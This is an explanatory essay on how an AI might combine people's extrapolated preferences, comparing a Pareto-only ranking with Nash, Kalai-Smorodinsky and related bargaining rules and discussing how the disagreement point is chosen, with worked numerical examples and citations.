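An AI could do nothing whenever people disagree, which is roughly Yudkowsky's advice about pizza toppings. In the example, this leads to S, the only option the ranking rejects. Doing nothing is also a choice with consequences, and treating it as the default gives the status quo special standing. A rule that requires everyone's consent before the AI may leave the status quo makes this standing explicit, but it adds a requirement to the Pareto-only ranking.

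Choosing at random among P, Q and R, which seems more neutral, would leave Chloe worse off in expectation than if the AI had stayed out. With equal chances of each, the expected utilities are about 7.3 for Ana, 4.7 for Ben and −0.3 for Chloe. The odds depend on how the AI lists its options. If P comes in two versions that differ only in a detail nobody cares about, its chance rises from a third to a half. A random draw may also be worse for everyone than another lottery. In the earlier case of two people who could have 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4, an equal draw among all three outcomes gives each person an expected 4.7, less than the 5 they expect from a coin toss between the first two.

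The AI might instead continue with whatever it is already doing unless it finds something better. It would then finish whichever of R and P it had started, so whoever set the starting point would make the decision.

Finally, another rule could choose among the undominated options, such as one from bargaining theory or a weighted sum of utilities. But a sum with positive weights never selects a dominated option, so an AI that used one would be an ordinary weighted utilitarian, and the Pareto-only ranking would make no difference to its choices.

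A unanimity rule can't settle the choice between these answers unless everyone happens to agree on one. In the example, Ana and Ben gain from drawing at random, but Chloe prefers doing nothing. The Pareto-only ranking therefore leaves these two procedures unranked, just as it leaves the plans unranked.

### Several choices in a row

The gaps cause further trouble when an AI can revise its choice. Suppose it may switch to any option that is not ranked below its current one. It starts with P, switches to R, which Ana and Ben prefer, and then switches to S, which Chloe prefers to R. The ranking allows both switches, but all three people end up worse off than under P.

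John Wentworth, a LessWrong contributor, suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should switch only to something it strictly prefers. This rule prevents the chain from P to S. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* pointed out that the rule can also make the agent miss a sure gain. If an AI at S can reach P only through R, it refuses R and stays at S. The commenter's alternative, called Caprice, allows the agent to take either of two unranked options but relies on it looking ahead. An AI that sees that R leads to P can then move to R.

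An AI can avoid the chain that ends in a loss if it remembers passing up P, because it can then refuse S, which is worse than P. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal proposal also posted on LessWrong, has the agent compare whole plans instead of single steps, so that it never foreseeably ends up with less than it could have had. A commenter objected that this still narrows the agent's options, only at the start.

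Either remedy keeps the AI away from dominated options, but neither determines which undominated option it should take. Memory also makes the AI's choices depend on its past. An AI that reached R after passing up P must refuse S, while one that was never offered P may accept S, even though R and S are unranked in both cases.

### Gambles that everyone wants

People can also agree about a lottery even when they disagree about each of its results. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) gives the example of a shopper who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Depending on a fair coin flip, the shopper either gains four apples and loses two oranges, or gains four oranges and loses two apples.

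The same numbers work for two people's utilities. If the coin decides who gains 4 and who loses 2, each expects to gain 1, so both want the toss and the Pareto-only ranking puts it above no change. But the ranking puts neither result above no change, because one person loses 2 either way. Once the coin has landed, the AI may no longer cite unanimity to justify carrying out the result.

Lederman finds it implausible that a lottery could be better than a certain outcome when none of its results is. The shopper will take home one of the two results, not the lottery. Lederman therefore explores a theory of incomplete preferences that gives up independence but keeps the principle ruling out such cases, called Negative Dominance. Tarsney and colleagues use a similar conflict to argue against incompleteness, though they think people who accept incompleteness would most naturally reject Negative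 Dominance. Anyone who applies the Pareto-only ranking to lotteries has to reject Negative Dominance, because the ranking follows every unanimous preference by definition.

### Harsanyi's theorem without completeness

The Pareto-only ranking breaks one of Harsanyi's premises because it doesn't compare every pair of lotteries. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a similar conclusion without that premise. They allow both individuals and the group to leave some pairs unranked, and they also drop continuity. They keep the unanimity conditions and a strong form of independence, in which mixing in a third option changes neither how two options compare nor whether they compare at all. They also require that if one person cannot compare two options and everyone else finds the first at least as good as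 the second, the group must not rank the second at least as high as the first.

For a finite population, the group's ranking still follows a sum of people's utilities, but a utility may now be a list of numbers, and two lists may have no ranking between them.

The Pareto-only ranking fits this description if each person has a separate place in the list. Ana's utility for R becomes (9, 0, 0), Ben's becomes (0, 9, 0) and Chloe's becomes (0, 0, −4), which add up to (9, 9, −4). One total ranks at least as high as another only if it is at least as high in every place. P, with (8, 1, 1), therefore beats S, with (0, 0, 0), while P and R remain unranked. This is a sum in the mathematical sense, but it only sets the three utilities side by side, so no gain to Ana or Ben can make up for a loss to Chloe.

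An earlier result by Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon makes the connection with utilitarianism clearer. As Kurata and Nakamura (2026) explain it in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, a planner with incomplete preferences has a set of utility functions and ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. If the planner respects unanimity, each function must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. When people's own preferences are complete, the Pareto-only ranking corresponds to the set of all such weighted sums. All of them rank P above S, but they differ in how they rank P, Q and R. The Pareto-only ranking therefore consists of the judgements that all weighted utilitarians share, whatever weights they use.

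A smaller set of weightings gives a more decisive ranking. If the AI required that nobody count more than 1.4 times as much as anyone else, every remaining weighting would favour R over both P and Q. But to set such a limit, the AI would have to compare people's utilities, which the Pareto-only ranking avoids.

Kurata and Nakamura add a principle for people who are undecided: if no individual considers one lottery at least as good as another, the planner must not do so either. Together with the usual unanimity condition, this means that if nobody can rank two lotteries, the planner must leave them unranked too. An AI that followed both principles could not rank options that every extrapolated person was unable to rank, but it could still choose weights to settle a conflict between people with definite preferences.

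The Pareto-only ranking avoids utilitarianism only in a limited sense. It passes the fixed-weights test as a ranking, because any weighted sum would compare pairs that it leaves unranked. But a utilitarian with positive weights would always choose an option the ranking permits, so an AI could follow it perfectly and still act as a utilitarian in every case. In the example, it permits R, the option that the plain sum picks. The ranking fails the inputs test because it uses only people's preferences between outcomes. It gives no special role to Chloe's position under the status quo, and an objection from someone who wants other people harmed blocks a comparison just as hers does.

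## The Nash bargaining solution

Bargaining theory can choose among options that the Pareto-only ranking leaves unranked, because it also uses the disagreement point, which is how each person would fare if the group failed to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule of this kind in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It selects the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point.

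### The axioms and the formula

Nash considered two people who could cooperate for mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither can affect the other without the other's consent, which rules out threats. All but the last of these assumptions suit extrapolated volitions better than real negotiators.

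Each possible agreement is a point whose coordinates are the two people's utilities. Lotteries are allowed, so the set of points is convex. A solution is a rule that selects one point from any such set once the disagreement point is known. Nash wanted the rule to meet four conditions, of which he listed the first three as axioms and built the fourth into his set-up:

- Pareto optimality: the rule never selects an option if another is better for both people.
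- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, both gain the same amount.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the selected one remains, the rule still selects it.
- Invariance: changing the zero or the unit of anyone's utility function does not change the selected option.

Only one rule meets all four. For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ and disagreement utilities d₁ to dₙ, it maximises

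(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

among the options that leave nobody below the disagreement point.

The proof for two people uses the freedom to choose units. It sets both zeros at the disagreement point and chooses units so that the option with the largest product gives each person 1. No available option can then give them more than 2 in total, because mixing a small chance of such an option into (1, 1) would produce a lottery with a product above 1. All the available points therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line where utilities add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, Pareto optimality and symmetry would select (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) remains the choice when the extra points are removed.

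Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that individual rationality, which requires an agreement to leave each party better off than the status quo, can replace Pareto optimality as an axiom. Together with the other axioms, it implies that the result is Pareto optimal.

### Why nobody has to compare utilities

Nash illustrated the rule with an example in which Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Each values a collection of goods at the sum of the values he places on its items.

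| Item | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Under the solution, Bill keeps only the box and Jack keeps only the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Maximizing the sum of their gains would instead leave the ball with Bill, who values it more. The gains would then be 14 and 4, with a higher total (18 instead of 17) but a lower product (56).

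Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by 11 doesn't change his preferences. It also doesn't change which trade has the highest product, because every trade's product is multiplied by 11. Maximizing the plain sum, however, would now give Jack all nine items, because his number for each would be higher than Bill's.

Changing the zero point of someone's utility scale makes no difference either, because the rule subtracts the disagreement utility. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra 2024) traces the subtraction to the invariance axiom. If a designer instead treated the status quo only as a floor and multiplied people's raw utilities, adding 100 to all of Ben's and Chloe's utilities would make P beat Q, by 81,608 to 53,040, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

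### The example and its implied weights

With the status quo S as the disagreement point, the gains in the example equal the utilities. Their product is 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 for Q and 8 × 1 × 1 = 8 for P. The rule excludes R because Chloe loses under it. It has to exclude such options explicitly, since a plan under which two of the three people lost would have a positive product.

Near any given option, a small change raises the product if the percentage increases in people's gains add up to more than the percentage decreases. One more unit raises Ana's gain by 20% when it is 5, and Chloe's by 50% when it is 2. Each person's utility therefore has an implied weight of one divided by that person's gain. At Q the weights are 1/5 for Ana, 1/4 for Ben and 1/2 for Chloe. Applying these weights to all the options gives the following figures.

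| Option | Ana's utility ÷ 5 | Ben's ÷ 4 | Chloe's ÷ 2 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.25 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1.8 | 2.25 | −2 | 2.05 | −2 |

Q has the highest weighted total. No lottery can do better, because a lottery's total is an average of its options' totals. No lottery has a product above 40 either. If three positive numbers add up to at most 3, their product is at most 1, and multiplying that product back by 5, 4 and 2 gives at most 40.

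Chloe's larger weight doesn't mean that she counts for more under the rule. If her utilities were ten times as large, her weight would be a tenth as large, and the outcome would be the same.

Whenever lotteries are available, the Nash solution maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities. Nash's rule derives the weights from the options and the disagreement point, whereas Harsanyi's theorem leaves them open.

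### How far this is from utilitarianism

The weights change with the options, so the rule passes the fixed-weights test. Suppose Dora values a first prize at 10 and a second prize at 1, Emil values them the other way round, and both get nothing without an agreement. If only the first prize is available, Nash's rule gives each of them a 50% chance of getting it. Dora expects 5 and Emil 0.5, so one unit of Emil's utility has ten times the weight of one of Dora's. If only the second prize is available, the chances are the same but the weights are reversed. No fixed weights can lead to even chances in both cases, since weights that make the two people tie over one prize would give the other prize to whoever values it more.

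The rule also passes the equal-weights test. If the utilities in the example are comparable, Nash's rule selects Q, while the plain sum selects R. It passes the inputs test because changing the disagreement point, which is what would happen without an agreement, can change the result even when everyone's preferences stay the same.

In a large population, the rule gives groups influence in proportion to their size. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies it to one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The paper treats the theories as bargainers and raises each theory's gain to the power of the probability the person assigns to it. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its probability makes no difference, because the exponents add up. The exponents of like-minded people add up in the same way. Suppose 80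 people out of 100 want one plan, 20 want another, and each gets 1 from the plan they want and 0 from the other plan or from disagreement. If the first plan has probability p, the product is p⁸⁰(1 − p)²⁰, which is highest when p is 0.8. The minority therefore keeps a 20% chance of getting its plan. The majority may well object to this, since maximizing the sum of gains would give them their plan for certain.

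Avoiding comparisons between people has a drawback in such cases. de Clippel (2009) restated Nash's axioms in terms of actual options and lotteries, and found that they single out Nash's rule only if preferences about unavailable options are also required to make no difference. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give an example against this sort of restriction. Under plan x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under plan y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. The four prefer x and the fifth prefers y.

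If disagreement gives each child whichever plan is worse for that child, the children are in the same position as the two blocs, and Nash's rule gives x an 80% chance. If disagreement instead means no toys for anyone and no cure, and each toy adds the same utility, the rule picks y with certainty. The four gain almost as much from y as from x, while the fifth gains nothing from x. The disagreement point therefore helps determine how much each person appears to have at stake, as well as protecting people from loss.

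The rule can also fail to give an answer. Nash considered only cases in which both parties could gain. If one person out of eight billion cannot gain from any plan, the product of everyone's gains is zero for every plan that leaves nobody worse off. The rule then scores a plan that helps everyone else enormously the same as one that helps nobody.

### Garrabrant's argument

Scott Garrabrant, a contributor to LessWrong, argues for the product by imagining someone who does not know which member of the group they will turn out to be. A utilitarian in that position maximises average utility, which requires a probability of being each person and a common scale for everyone's utilities. An egalitarian maximises the utility of the worst-off person, which requires a zero point for each person and also a common scale. Garrabrant thinks there is some hope of working out the probabilities and the zero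 points, but he has no proposal for the scale.

The product rule does not need a common unit for different people's utilities. Garrabrant would maximise the average logarithm of people's expected gains above the zero points. Changing someone's unit only adds a constant to the logarithm, so the choice stays the same. With equal probabilities this is Nash's rule, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Unequal probabilities become exponents on the gains in the product, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version.

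Garrabrant then proves that if each person's utility is rescaled so that everyone gains exactly 1 from the selected option, the utilitarian and the egalitarian would both select that option too. In the table of implied weights, Q has both the highest total and the highest minimum. No lottery can raise the minimum above 1, because the total would then exceed Q's total of 3.

Utility monsters can't gain influence under the product rule merely by having larger or smaller numbers. Garrabrant calls the familiar kind, which takes over a utilitarian sum, Cookie Monster. He adds Oscar the Grouch, whose utility barely rises whatever anyone does, and who takes over an egalitarian rule.

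The argument will not persuade someone who already has a way to compare utilities. It shows that the two moral views agree when utilities are measured on one particular scale, but that scale is chosen after the rule has produced its answer. If the original numbers correctly measure Ana's and Ben's gains from R, a utilitarian will still prefer R. Garrabrant would reply that fairness may be a reason to bargain even when comparisons are possible. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later post on LessWrong, builds up his theory in smaller steps.

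### The Kalai-Smorodinsky alternative

The most disputed of Nash's axioms is independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1975, the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with monotonicity. This axiom applies when the available options change but the first person's largest possible gain stays the same. If, for any gain the first person might get, the second person can still get at least as much as before, then the second person should not end up worse off.

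Nash's rule can violate this condition. Suppose two people can have gains of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 7.5 and 7.5, or any lottery among these. Nash's rule selects 7.5 each. If they also gain an option that gives the first person 10 and the second 7, the rule selects it, because the product of the gains is 70 instead of 56.25. The second person loses half a unit, even though that person's prospects have only improved.

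The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain they could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. In this case it gives each person 7.5 before the new option appears and about 7.7 afterwards. It doesn't require comparing utilities between people, because changing the unit of someone's utility changes their gain and their largest possible gain by the same factor.

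In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the largest possible gains are 8.2, about 5.7 and 2. Ana's comes from an 80% chance of P and a 20% chance of R, which leaves Chloe with an expected utility of 0. The rule that gives everyone the same share of their largest gain selects a lottery with about a 78% chance of Q, 14% of P and 8% of R. Each person's expected gain is then about 70% of their largest. But R could still happen and leave Chloe at −4, because the rule protects only her expected utility. Nash's rule also protects only expected utility, although in this example it selects a single outcome with certainty.

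Without independence of irrelevant alternatives, options nobody takes can affect the result. If two people divide 10 units, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give them 5 each. If the first person cannot receive more than 5, Nash's rule still gives each person 5, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the first person 3⅓ and the second 6⅔. An AI's designers have to decide which options are possible, and under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, including or excluding one extravagant plan that only Ana wants could change what everyone gets.

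### Preferring the toss to either result

Nash's rule violates Harsanyi's premise that the group obeys expected utility theory. Suppose two people want a prize that cannot be divided. Whoever gets it gains 1 and the other gains 0, so the product of their gains is 0. If a fair coin decides, each has an expected gain of one half, and the product is one quarter. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results, as Diamond thought a group should.

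This violates independence, because the two results are equally good by the rule's standard, so a mixture of them should be no better than either. Peitler and Schlag observe that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also violates the axioms of expected utility theory.

The problem has practical consequences if the people bargain again after the toss. Suppose the first person wins but has not yet received the prize. Both ways of awarding it are still possible, and the disagreement point has not changed, so the rule requires another toss. An AI that applied the rule again before every action would keep tossing and never award the prize.

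One might try to avoid this by calculating the product for each final outcome and then averaging. An AI that maximised this expected product would obey expected utility theory, but it could override everyone's wishes. Suppose a coin toss gives two people either gains of 9 and 1 or gains of 1 and 9. Each person expects 5, so both prefer the toss to a certain gain of 4 each. Nash's rule also favours the toss, because the product of expected gains is 25 for the toss and 16 for the certain option. But both results of the toss have a product of 9, so its expected product is 9, and the AI would choose the certain option, with its product of 16. Nash's rule respects agreement about gambles because it multiplies after averaging, which is also why it breaks independence.

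Garrabrant accepts this consequence. He describes a married couple, Alice and Bob, who must move to Atlanta or Boston unless Bob gets a job in California. Bob has an 80% chance of getting the job. The following gains fit his story.

| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 |
| California | 2 | 10 |

If California were not a possibility, the product rule would pick Boston, by 6 to 3. But before they hear about the job, the best plan is to move to California if Bob gets it and to Atlanta if he doesn't. This gives Alice an expected gain of 2.2 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 18, compared with 17.2 if Boston is the fallback. Bob does so well if he gets the job that it seems fair for Alice to have her way if he doesn't.

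When the job falls through, somebody might offer to move the couple to Boston for a penny, expecting them to pay to abandon their own plan. Garrabrant answered that they would refuse, because their idea of fairness includes what would have happened if Bob had got the job. One critic replied that both would do better if they moved to Boston and Bob compensated Alice. Garrabrant agreed that this would be better if compensation were easy, but said he had chosen an example where the decision was too large for that. Another critic accepted the product as a procedure for making decisions but objected to calling its results a group's preferences.

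### Committing in advance

Stuart Armstrong had raised the problem of timing in 2010, in the LessWrong post *If you don't know the name of the game, just tell*. Two people can split €4 as 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1, and they get nothing if they disagree. One other option gives one of them an aircraft carrier and the other nothing. If they already know who can have the carrier, both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule give that person roughly a half chance of it. But if they bargain before they know, and each is equally likely to be that person, they should agree that whoever can have the carrier gets it, because each then has a half chance of a carrier instead of a quarter.

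Dora and Emil face the same problem. If each prize is equally likely to be on offer, tossing a coin for it gives each of them an expected value of 2.75, while agreeing to give it to whoever values it at 10 gives each of them 5.

Armstrong proved that, apart from ties, a plan covering several possible bargains is undominated only if it maximises the same weighted sum of people's utilities in each. He concluded that people who do not know which bargains they will face should fix the weights in advance and ignore fairness in individual cases. The same holds for a series of independent bargains. But agreeing on the weights is itself a bargain, and he conceded that people might use Nash's rule for it.

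A commenter objected that Armstrong had not found a flaw in Nash's rule, since an agreement that is undominated once people know how the coin landed can still be dominated given what they knew before the toss. In the commenter's view, Armstrong was recommending consistency over time, much as John Rawls recommended choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own place in society. The commenter doubted that consistency is always wise, because fairness exists to help people with different aims cooperate. If new information shows that one of them has nothing more to gain, that person's only reason to stay in the agreement is a promise made before they knew this.

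Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a Pareto-optimal rule must be utilitarian if it meets a linearity condition, which in effect means that it makes no difference whether people settle matters before or after an uncertainty resolves. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* describes a similar result by Myerson, that the utilitarian sum is the only bargaining solution for which this timing makes no difference.

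Another LessWrong commenter defended Nash's rule by comparing the problem to a counterfactual mugging. In that thought experiment, a coin lands badly for you and someone asks you to pay. You gain nothing by paying now, but before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays, because such a person gets a reward if the coin lands the other way. The usual answer is to follow the plan you would have chosen before the toss. On this view, people should apply Nash's rule once, to complete plans, using the probabilities they had at the start.

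This makes Nash's rule consistent, but people may disagree about when the start was. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, Dora and Emil compete for the prize that is worth 10 to her and 1 to him. In the other, the only possible agreement gives Dora 1 and Emil 10. If they wait to apply Nash's rule until they know which situation they are in, Dora expects 3 and Emil expects 5.25. If they apply it in advance, Dora gets the prize in the first situation, so she expects 5.5 and Emil expects 5. Dora therefore wants to settle now, while Emil wants to wait. Someone has to fix the date of the bargain, and for CEV that would presumably be the designers.

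Bargaining once also removes much of the difference from utilitarianism. The winning plan maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, with the same weights in every situation it covers. For Alice and Bob, the weights are 1/2.2 and 1/8.2, which favour Atlanta if the job falls through. The bargaining sets these weights, and an AI that carried out the plan would then act as a weighted utilitarian, except that it would also have to hold any lotteries agreed for cases where the weighted sum ties.

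In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong sets the weights differently. For each party, he measures the difference in utility between the default and a world devoted entirely to that party's aims. He rescales each utility function so that this difference equals 1, then adds the functions. If one party starts with a galaxy's resources and the other with a single leaf, the second has vastly more to gain, so its utilities shrink and the first party dominates the sum. Armstrong considers this appropriate because it reflects their relative power. Using this method to combine everyone's extrapolated volitions would carry existing inequalities into the AI's goals.

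Peitler and Schlag ignore the default and scale each person's utility so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1. In one version they use only the options currently available, so the weights can change when the options do. In the other they use every possible alternative, available or not, which keeps the weights fixed. Both versions obey expected utility theory within a single choice, but neither guarantees that everyone does at least as well as under the status quo.

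### Letting AIs negotiate

In January 2010, a LessWrong contributor suggested having AIs do the bargaining instead of calculating a solution from a formula. The designers would create one AI for each person, with that person's utility function. At a set time, a random draw would select one of the AIs to take over the universe. Until then, the AIs could negotiate, with help enforcing any agreement. The disagreement point is therefore a lottery over each person's ideal world, and the AIs would look for something they all preferred to it. If they all agreed on a plan, the outcome would be the same whichever AI won the draw.

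The contributor saw two advantages. AIs will need to be able to negotiate with each other anyway, and an equal chance in the draw seemed to give everyone equal bargaining power. The proposal also avoids comparing people's utilities. But it doesn't specify which agreement the AIs would reach, and different bargaining theories predict different ones. If the AIs are equally skilled and know each other's preferences, Nash's assumptions about the bargainers hold, so his solution is a natural prediction.

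One commenter objected that a person who wants 6 units of something could program an AI to want 12 and then trade the difference for concessions. Reading utility functions directly from people's brains would prevent such false reports, but people might still change their preferences beforehand to gain an advantage. Another commenter expected powerful people to reject equal bargaining power. The contributor replied that the AIs could start with unequal power if equality proved impractical or immoral, since the main idea was to use supervised bargaining to combine preferences. To prevent the AIs from fighting, a supervising process could confine them to negotiation and release only the winner of the draw.

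Another objection was that merging the preferences directly should do at least as well as any negotiation, because a direct method could use solutions that bargainers would never reach. The contributor agreed that negotiation was probably not the best method, but still thought it better than earlier proposals. Nobody in the discussion had a direct method. One participant worried that the search for one might be circular, because the right way to combine human preferences may depend on what humans prefer. The critic rejected this way of posing the problem, but was still working out what kind of mathematical object a preference is.

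## Choosing the disagreement point

When a union and an employer fail to agree, the workers may strike, and both sides can estimate what that would cost them. An AI that combines extrapolated volitions by Nash's formula calculates the result without any negotiation that could fail, so its designers have to choose the disagreement point. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, faces the same difficulty with agents in distant parts of the universe who might cooperate without ever communicating.

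One option is to set the disagreement point at what would have happened if nobody had built the AI. That might be ordinary life, a war, or somebody else launching a worse AI, and each forecast gives people a different fallback (their utility at the disagreement point). Even a perfect forecast would not show that this is the right starting point for dividing the gains.

### How much the result depends on it

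Suppose n people divide one unit of a resource, and each values it linearly. Their fallbacks are d₁ to dₙ, which add up to D, a number below 1. A product of gains with a fixed total is largest when the gains are equal, so Nash's rule gives person i

dᵢ + (1 − D)/n,

which is that person's fallback plus an equal share of the surplus. If your fallback rises by x, you receive x more at the start, but the surplus shrinks by x and your share of it by x/n. Your result therefore rises by x(1 − 1/n).

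If two people have fallbacks of 0.4 and 0 and split the surplus of 0.6 equally, they end with 0.7 and 0.3. With equal fallbacks they would have ended with 0.5 each, so the first person keeps half of the 0.4 advantage. Among ten people, a person would keep 90% of any such advantage. Among eight billion, they would keep all but one part in eight billion, because almost all of the loss from the smaller surplus would fall on everyone else.

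Diminishing returns can make the dependence stronger. If each person's utility is the square root of their share, fallback shares of 0.4 and 0 lead to a division of about 0.78 and 0.22. The person whose fallback is 0 gains so much utility from a small share that giving them more raises the product only a little.

How much this matters depends on the size of the surplus. Suppose that, under the linear formula, everything people now own amounts to a thousandth of what the AI could provide. Someone with a thousand times the average wealth would get about twice the average share. If present wealth were half of the future total, the same person would get about 500 times the average.

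### The main candidates

The status quo is the simplest fallback to explain, since it lets the designers promise that nobody can expect to lose by the AI's arrival. But it favours people with wealth and power, and anyone content with the world as it is, while a prisoner's fallback would include imprisonment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* similarly objects that fallbacks based on people's relative strength in a "state of nature", without government or law, leave very little room for redistribution, so the resulting theory of justice fails even a minimal standard of impartiality.

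Giving everyone an equal share of resources as the fallback would remove inherited advantages. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use a similar fallback for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They imagine that each theory has a representative, who receives a share of the person's money in proportion to the theory's probability. The representatives may spend their money as they like or make deals that benefit them all.

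In one example, Jane wants to give away her savings and is equally torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that condemns creating anyone. If each theory's representative spent half the money, one would fund a fertility programme and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both representatives therefore prefer to give everything to a charity that supplies malaria nets. If spending all the money on a theory's favourite programme scores 10 under that theory, the nets score 3 and the split scores 0 under both.

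This example also shows a problem with equal shares among persons, which is that a share's value depends on how everyone else uses theirs. People with cheap tastes and friendly neighbours would have high fallbacks, while people who need expensive medical care, or whose neighbours want to undo whatever they build, would have low ones. Equal shares can also leave little to bargain about. If two people have equal budgets and no interest in each other's favourite project, both will switch to a third project only if each finds it at least half as good as their favourite, since the joint project would get twice the money.

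Game theorists often set the disagreement point at the most that each player could secure if everyone else did their worst. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, considers this a horrible starting point for humanity, because for each person it means a world where everyone else is trying to make their life as bad as possible. It favours whoever could best withstand such treatment. A commenter in an online discussion of her view defended the choice, arguing that nobody could end up below this point and that people who accept such a low baseline will accept a wider range of agreements. But the guarantee offers very little protection, because it only rules out outcomes worse than the worst that eight billion people could do to someone.

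Using a world without people as the disagreement point treats everyone alike in one sense, since nobody has possessions or power in it, but it favours those who value human existence least. If even one person most prefers an empty world, no other outcome can be better for that person than disagreement, so the bargaining solution is the empty world.

In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the AI has four options. If a designer sets each person's fallback at their worst option, the result depends on whether the designer includes the dominated option S.

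| Disagreement point | Fallbacks | Nash's rule selects | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo S | 0, 0, 0 | Q | 5, 4, 2 |
| Each person's worst of all four options | 0, 0, −4 | 66.3% Q, 33.7% R | 6.3, 5.7, −0.02 |
| Each person's worst undominated option | 5, 1, −4 | 27.2% P, 19.3% Q, 53.5% R | 8.0, 5.9, −1.5 |

The people, their preferences and the plans are the same in every row. Chloe did well under Nash's rule only because the designer chose S as the disagreement point. If her fallback is the −4 she would get from R, the rule counts any chance of avoiding R as a gain for her and requires her to concede something in return.

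### Improving a fallback before the bargain

If people can influence the fallback, they have a reason to do so before bargaining begins. In the linear case, someone who takes x from another person beforehand keeps all of it, however many people take part, because the fallbacks still add up to the same total, so the surplus doesn't change.

People can also gain by threatening to harm others. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong post by Diffractor, considers two players whose fallbacks depend on the damage each could do to the other. A player who acquires a weapon that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid being hit by can demand $500 for not using it, because the formula splits the surplus equally and cutting the other player's fallback by 1,000 raises the surplus by 1,000. Among billions of people, a threat against one person gains the threatener almost nothing,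 but a threat that cuts everyone else's fallback by x gains as much as raising one's own by x.

People may also refuse to help each other. Suppose Dora and Emil have fallbacks of 0 and would split one unit equally. Before they bargain, Dora could make a change that raises her fallback to 0.1 and Emil's to 0.3. Both would then be better off if they failed to agree. But the surplus over their fallbacks would fall to 0.6. If they split that equally, Dora would end with 0.4 instead of 0.5, so she does better by not making the change.

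In 1953, Nash extended his theory to include threats. The players first choose what they would do if talks failed, knowing that these choices will set the disagreement point. Treutlein shows with an example that this can leave somebody worse off than without bargaining. In the example, two players each get 3 if each responds as well as possible to the other (a Nash equilibrium). With that as the disagreement point, Nash's rule would give both 4. But the second player can threaten an action that leaves the first with −3 at best and the second with 2. Those payoffs then become the disagreement point, and the rule gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75.

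One of the axioms Nash used to justify this version is that a player never does better by having fewer options. Diffractor rejects a similar axiom, using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A sensible opponent will swerve if your car never had a steering wheel, but can demand that you swerve some of the time if it has one, so the extra option leaves you worse off.

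Diffractor would count only fallback actions that each side would want to carry out if bargaining failed. This excludes threats made purely for advantage, but many combinations of fallback actions usually meet the condition, and there is no obvious way to choose among them. With more than two players, one also has to decide whether those left out of a deal would act separately or together. One commenter suggested using what actually happens when bargaining fails, but noted that nobody observes this if bargaining always succeeds.

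For CEV, the designers could measure fallbacks as of a date before anyone knew the bargain was coming. Later thefts and threats would then have no effect, but earlier ones still would.

### Kosoy's recursive proposal

A person's fallback could instead depend on how the others would cooperate without them. In Treutlein's example, three players who each pursue their own aims get 5, 5 and 15, because the third benefits from what the other two happen to do. If the first two cooperate, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. A disagreement point of 5, 5 and 15 therefore guarantees the third player more than the other two have any reason to allow.

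Kosoy builds such a fallback in steps:

1. For one person, choose whatever that person likes best.
2. For a larger group, leave out each member in turn, and find the solution for the remaining people in a world where the omitted member does not exist.
3. Set each person's fallback at the lowest utility they get in any of these solutions.
4. Apply Nash's rule to the whole group from these fallbacks.

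A group of three therefore requires a solution for each pair, which in turn requires a solution for each individual. A person's lowest utility usually comes from the solution that leaves that person out. Kosoy takes the minimum anyway to ensure that some achievable outcome is at least as good as the fallback for everybody.

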